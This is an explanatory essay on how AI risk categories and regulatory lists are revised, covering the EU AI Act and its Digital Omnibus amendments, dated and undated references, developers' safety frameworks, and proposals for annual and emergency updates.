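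Changing an AI risk category should be much cheaper for each user, because the Repository has only 24 subdomains and nobody's payment depends on choosing the right one. Costs would rise if regulators or insurers attached duties or prices to the categories.

### How the EU changes its lists

The AI Act contains several lists of risky uses and practices, and some are much easier to change than others:

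| List | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | European Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| The eight areas that contain high-risk uses, such as education and employment | European Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| High-risk uses within those areas | European Commission | Delegated act |
| Codes for the types of AI that an outside assessor may check | European Commission | Delegated act |

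A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers a law gives it. Parliament and the Council have three months to block one, and either can extend this by another three. To add a high-risk use, the Commission has to show that the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection.

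Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the high-risk uses or the prohibited practices. It must also review the eight areas by August 2028 and every four years after that. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, did not change these duties or the list of high-risk uses.

The division between areas and uses works well when a new risk arises in an area already listed. If employers began to use AI agents to negotiate pay with job applicants, for example, the Commission could add this use under employment. But a companion chatbot that harms lonely users would probably fit none of the eight areas, so classifying it as high-risk would require new legislation.

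Changing the law can take years. Apps that create fake nude images of real people existed long before the AI Act, but the Act did not specifically prohibit them when the EU adopted it in June 2024. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, more than 29 months after the EU adopted the Act.

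Adding a use to a list also achieves little until the duties attached to the list apply. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. If the Commission added a use today, developers of systems for that use would have no new high-risk duties for a year.

The EU's new codes for outside assessors show that even a new list is hard to keep current. The EU put "Agentic AI" under a code for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", although companies already use agents widely. Most current agents run on general-purpose models, which have their own code, so an assessor may not know which code to apply for. The Commission can create a separate code for agents by delegated act, but it would then have to work out which assessors approved under the "emerging" code were competent to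 check agents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more flexible. Companies that sign it must assess the four risks it names and also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, using evidence such as incident reports. A company can add a risk without waiting for anyone to revise the code. But each company judges for itself whether a new risk is serious enough, and has little reason to give itself more work.

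### Dated and undated references

A law, contract or standard can refer to a particular edition of a catalogue, in which case only that edition applies. If it refers to the latest edition instead, any new edition applies automatically. Standards bodies call these dated and undated references.

If a contract requires a supplier to assess every subdomain in "version 2 of the Repository", the supplier must assess 23 subdomains, which do not include multi-agent risks. If the contract instead says "the latest version", the supplier has also had to assess multi-agent risks since April 2025, even if neither party noticed the change.

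When US federal agencies make an outside publication part of a regulation, they have to cite a specific dated edition. A later edition has no legal effect until the agency adopts it. This gives people a chance to object, but regulations can go on citing old editions for years.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through an internal review and follow a recognised risk framework. One framework that qualifies is the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI. Because this reference is undated, if NIST removed a risk from the profile, a company could stop reviewing that risk and still rely on the defence, even though Texas lawmakers had not voted on the change. This could easily matter in practice, because the White House has instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main framework.

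Dated references, which cite a specific edition of a catalogue, are better for anything that carries a penalty, because people need to know what the law requires. Undated references, which always point to the latest edition, suit advice and internal checklists, where an unexpected change does little harm. The main weakness of dated references is that they go out of date. A regulator can reduce this problem by promising to decide whether to adopt each new edition within, say, six months of its publication.

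### Developers' frameworks and new risks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the severe risks they test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of these documents on 65 criteria. One criterion covered what happens when a company discovers a new risk after releasing a model. For a high score, the discovery had to lead to new analysis of how the harm could occur and, where necessary, changes to the company's existing risk models.

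| Company | Score for adding new risks |
|---|---|
| Meta | 75% |
| G42 | 25% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | 10% each |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI | 0% each |

Meta scored highest because it allows for "entirely new risk domains" in its framework and promises new tests for threats that its experts identify. It also describes regular workshops to look for threats, but does not say how often they take place. Its process for adding a risk starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, which could be too late.

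The companies scored even lower on looking for unknown risks before release. Nine scored zero and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had promised a team effort to find and add new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in its successor.

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second on this criterion. Some companies have revised their documents since the review, including Anthropic, which published a new version in February 2026.

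Readers can learn almost nothing about how a company handles new risks from its overall score, because the criterion for adding new risks makes up only about 0.6% of the total under the review's weights. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Meta had 21%.

The review also depends on risk catalogues. It gives companies credit for covering the main risks in published research, and cites the 2024 preprint on the Repository as an example of that research. That edition of the Repository had no multi-agent subdomain, and the review's list of main risks does not mention multi-agent risks. A company could therefore ignore these risks without losing marks for coverage.

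A good mechanism would combine the best parts of these frameworks. The company would look for new risks on fixed dates and after every serious incident, and name the person who decides whether to add each one. It would set a deadline for designing a test, then publish a change log with its reasons. The log is important because companies don't always explain their changes. Google DeepMind, for example, merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one during the review without saying why. The EU's code of practice now requires signatories to keep such a log.

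Companies have a legal reason to avoid firm promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a developer promised to test every new risk within 30 days, it could be fined for taking 40, while a developer that had promised nothing would face no fine for the same delay. Regulators could remove the advantage of promising nothing by requiring every framework to include a process for new risks.

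### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 an executive order told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Companies' duties therefore stayed the same, but agencies have to change the wording of their documents.

The new name can distort research that relies on keywords. Suppose federal agencies publish 200 documents about AI each year, then start using only the new term in 150 of them. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find only 50, and government interest in AI would seem to have fallen by 75%. Anyone who collects governance documents now has to search for both terms.

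AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean something else: a system far more capable than people, which would raise severe risks of its own. A coder who finds "risks from Super Intelligence" in a federal document could file a passage about a hiring tool under loss of control. Coders should use the document's definition of the term, and catalogues should list the new name as a synonym without changing their own categories.

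Renaming a category takes little work if the catalogue uses permanent identifiers. Changing what the category covers takes much more, even if the name stays the same. For example, the Omnibus narrowed the AI Act's definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Manufacturers have to check their products against the new definition, although the term has not changed.

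### The case for stable categories

The best argument for keeping categories stable is that changes create work for users who did not choose them. A company that has spent months linking its controls to a catalogue may reasonably stop adopting new versions if the categories change every year. Companies would then use different versions, and the catalogue would no longer give them a shared language.

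Frequent changes also make legal duties less certain. Golpayegani and colleagues note that delegated acts are meant to keep the AI Act up to date with technology, but leave companies unsure what the law will require and what information they should keep. A developer might collect the wrong records for years and then be unable to recreate the right ones. Frequent changes also interrupt trend data, although bridge coding can partly reconnect it.

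Every revision also gives interested parties a chance to influence the result. A company can save a lot of money if its product falls outside a high-risk category, so it has good reason to lobby over a definition that few members of the public will read. Campaigners have reason to push for new categories, because a category devoted to their cause can attract funding and attention.

### The case for changing them

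A harm without a category may end up with nobody responsible for addressing it. Companies have no test for it, incident forms have no box for it, and each regulator can assume that another is handling it. The consequences fall on the people harmed, who are usually less organised than the companies that would pay for a category change. Apps that generate fake sexual images spread while the women and children depicted had to wait for a specific EU ban.

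A frozen list can also give false reassurance. A company that has assessed every listed risk may believe it has covered everything important, and an auditor who uses the same list will agree.

Freezing the categories does not prevent lobbying. Companies can lobby to keep an outdated list, which may be easier than lobbying to change one because they only have to cause delay.

As with the timing of updates, whether to change a category depends on the severity of the harm. Filing a few cases in an imperfect category for a year is usually better than making hundreds of organisations adapt to a change, but not if the risk could kill many people.

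### Compromises

Maintainers can keep the broad categories for many years and change the subcategories more often, so that users who need only a rough picture can ignore most changes. The EU's high-risk list works this way. The main weakness of this approach is that some harms fit none of the broad categories, as with harms outside the EU list's eight areas. A catalogue therefore needs a top-level category for harms that fit nowhere else, and someone responsible for reviewing it.

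American diagnosis codes normally change on 1 October each year, so hospitals and software companies can plan for the work. AI risk catalogues could also set one fixed date a year for category changes, and skip it when none are needed. An annual date would come around more often than the 20-month interval from the earlier model, but most years should bring only small changes to subcategories.

The EU published the Omnibus a little over four months before its new bans took effect. That is probably enough time to change a form, but may be too short to design a new test. Besides giving notice, regulators can accept both old and new categories for a while. In the first year of ICD-10, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, agreed not to reject doctors' claims just because a code was too general, if it came from the right family. A similar rule for AI incident reports would let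 companies report on time while they learned the new categories, but data from the overlap period would be less precise.

Some changes cannot wait for the next scheduled update, so a catalogue needs an emergency route. The United States limited updates to its diagnosis codes from 2011 to 2016 so that the health system could prepare for ICD-10, but still allowed codes for new diseases and technologies. In 2020 it brought forward its new code for COVID-19 from October to 1 April. The World Health Organization had kept a block of codes free for emergencies, so countries could add the disease without renumbering existing codes.

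AI risk catalogues could reserve a few identifiers in the same way. Two senior maintainers could approve a provisional category within days if there was credible evidence of a severe new risk. The category should expire after a year unless it passes the usual tests, so that campaigners and companies can't use this route to avoid normal review.

These compromises work best together. A yearly date for changes would be too slow without an emergency route, and if maintainers did not keep to that date, they would soon use the emergency route for ordinary changes. A small team without the money or staff for all four should start with the emergency route and a public notice of each change, because these cost little and deal with the most serious harms.
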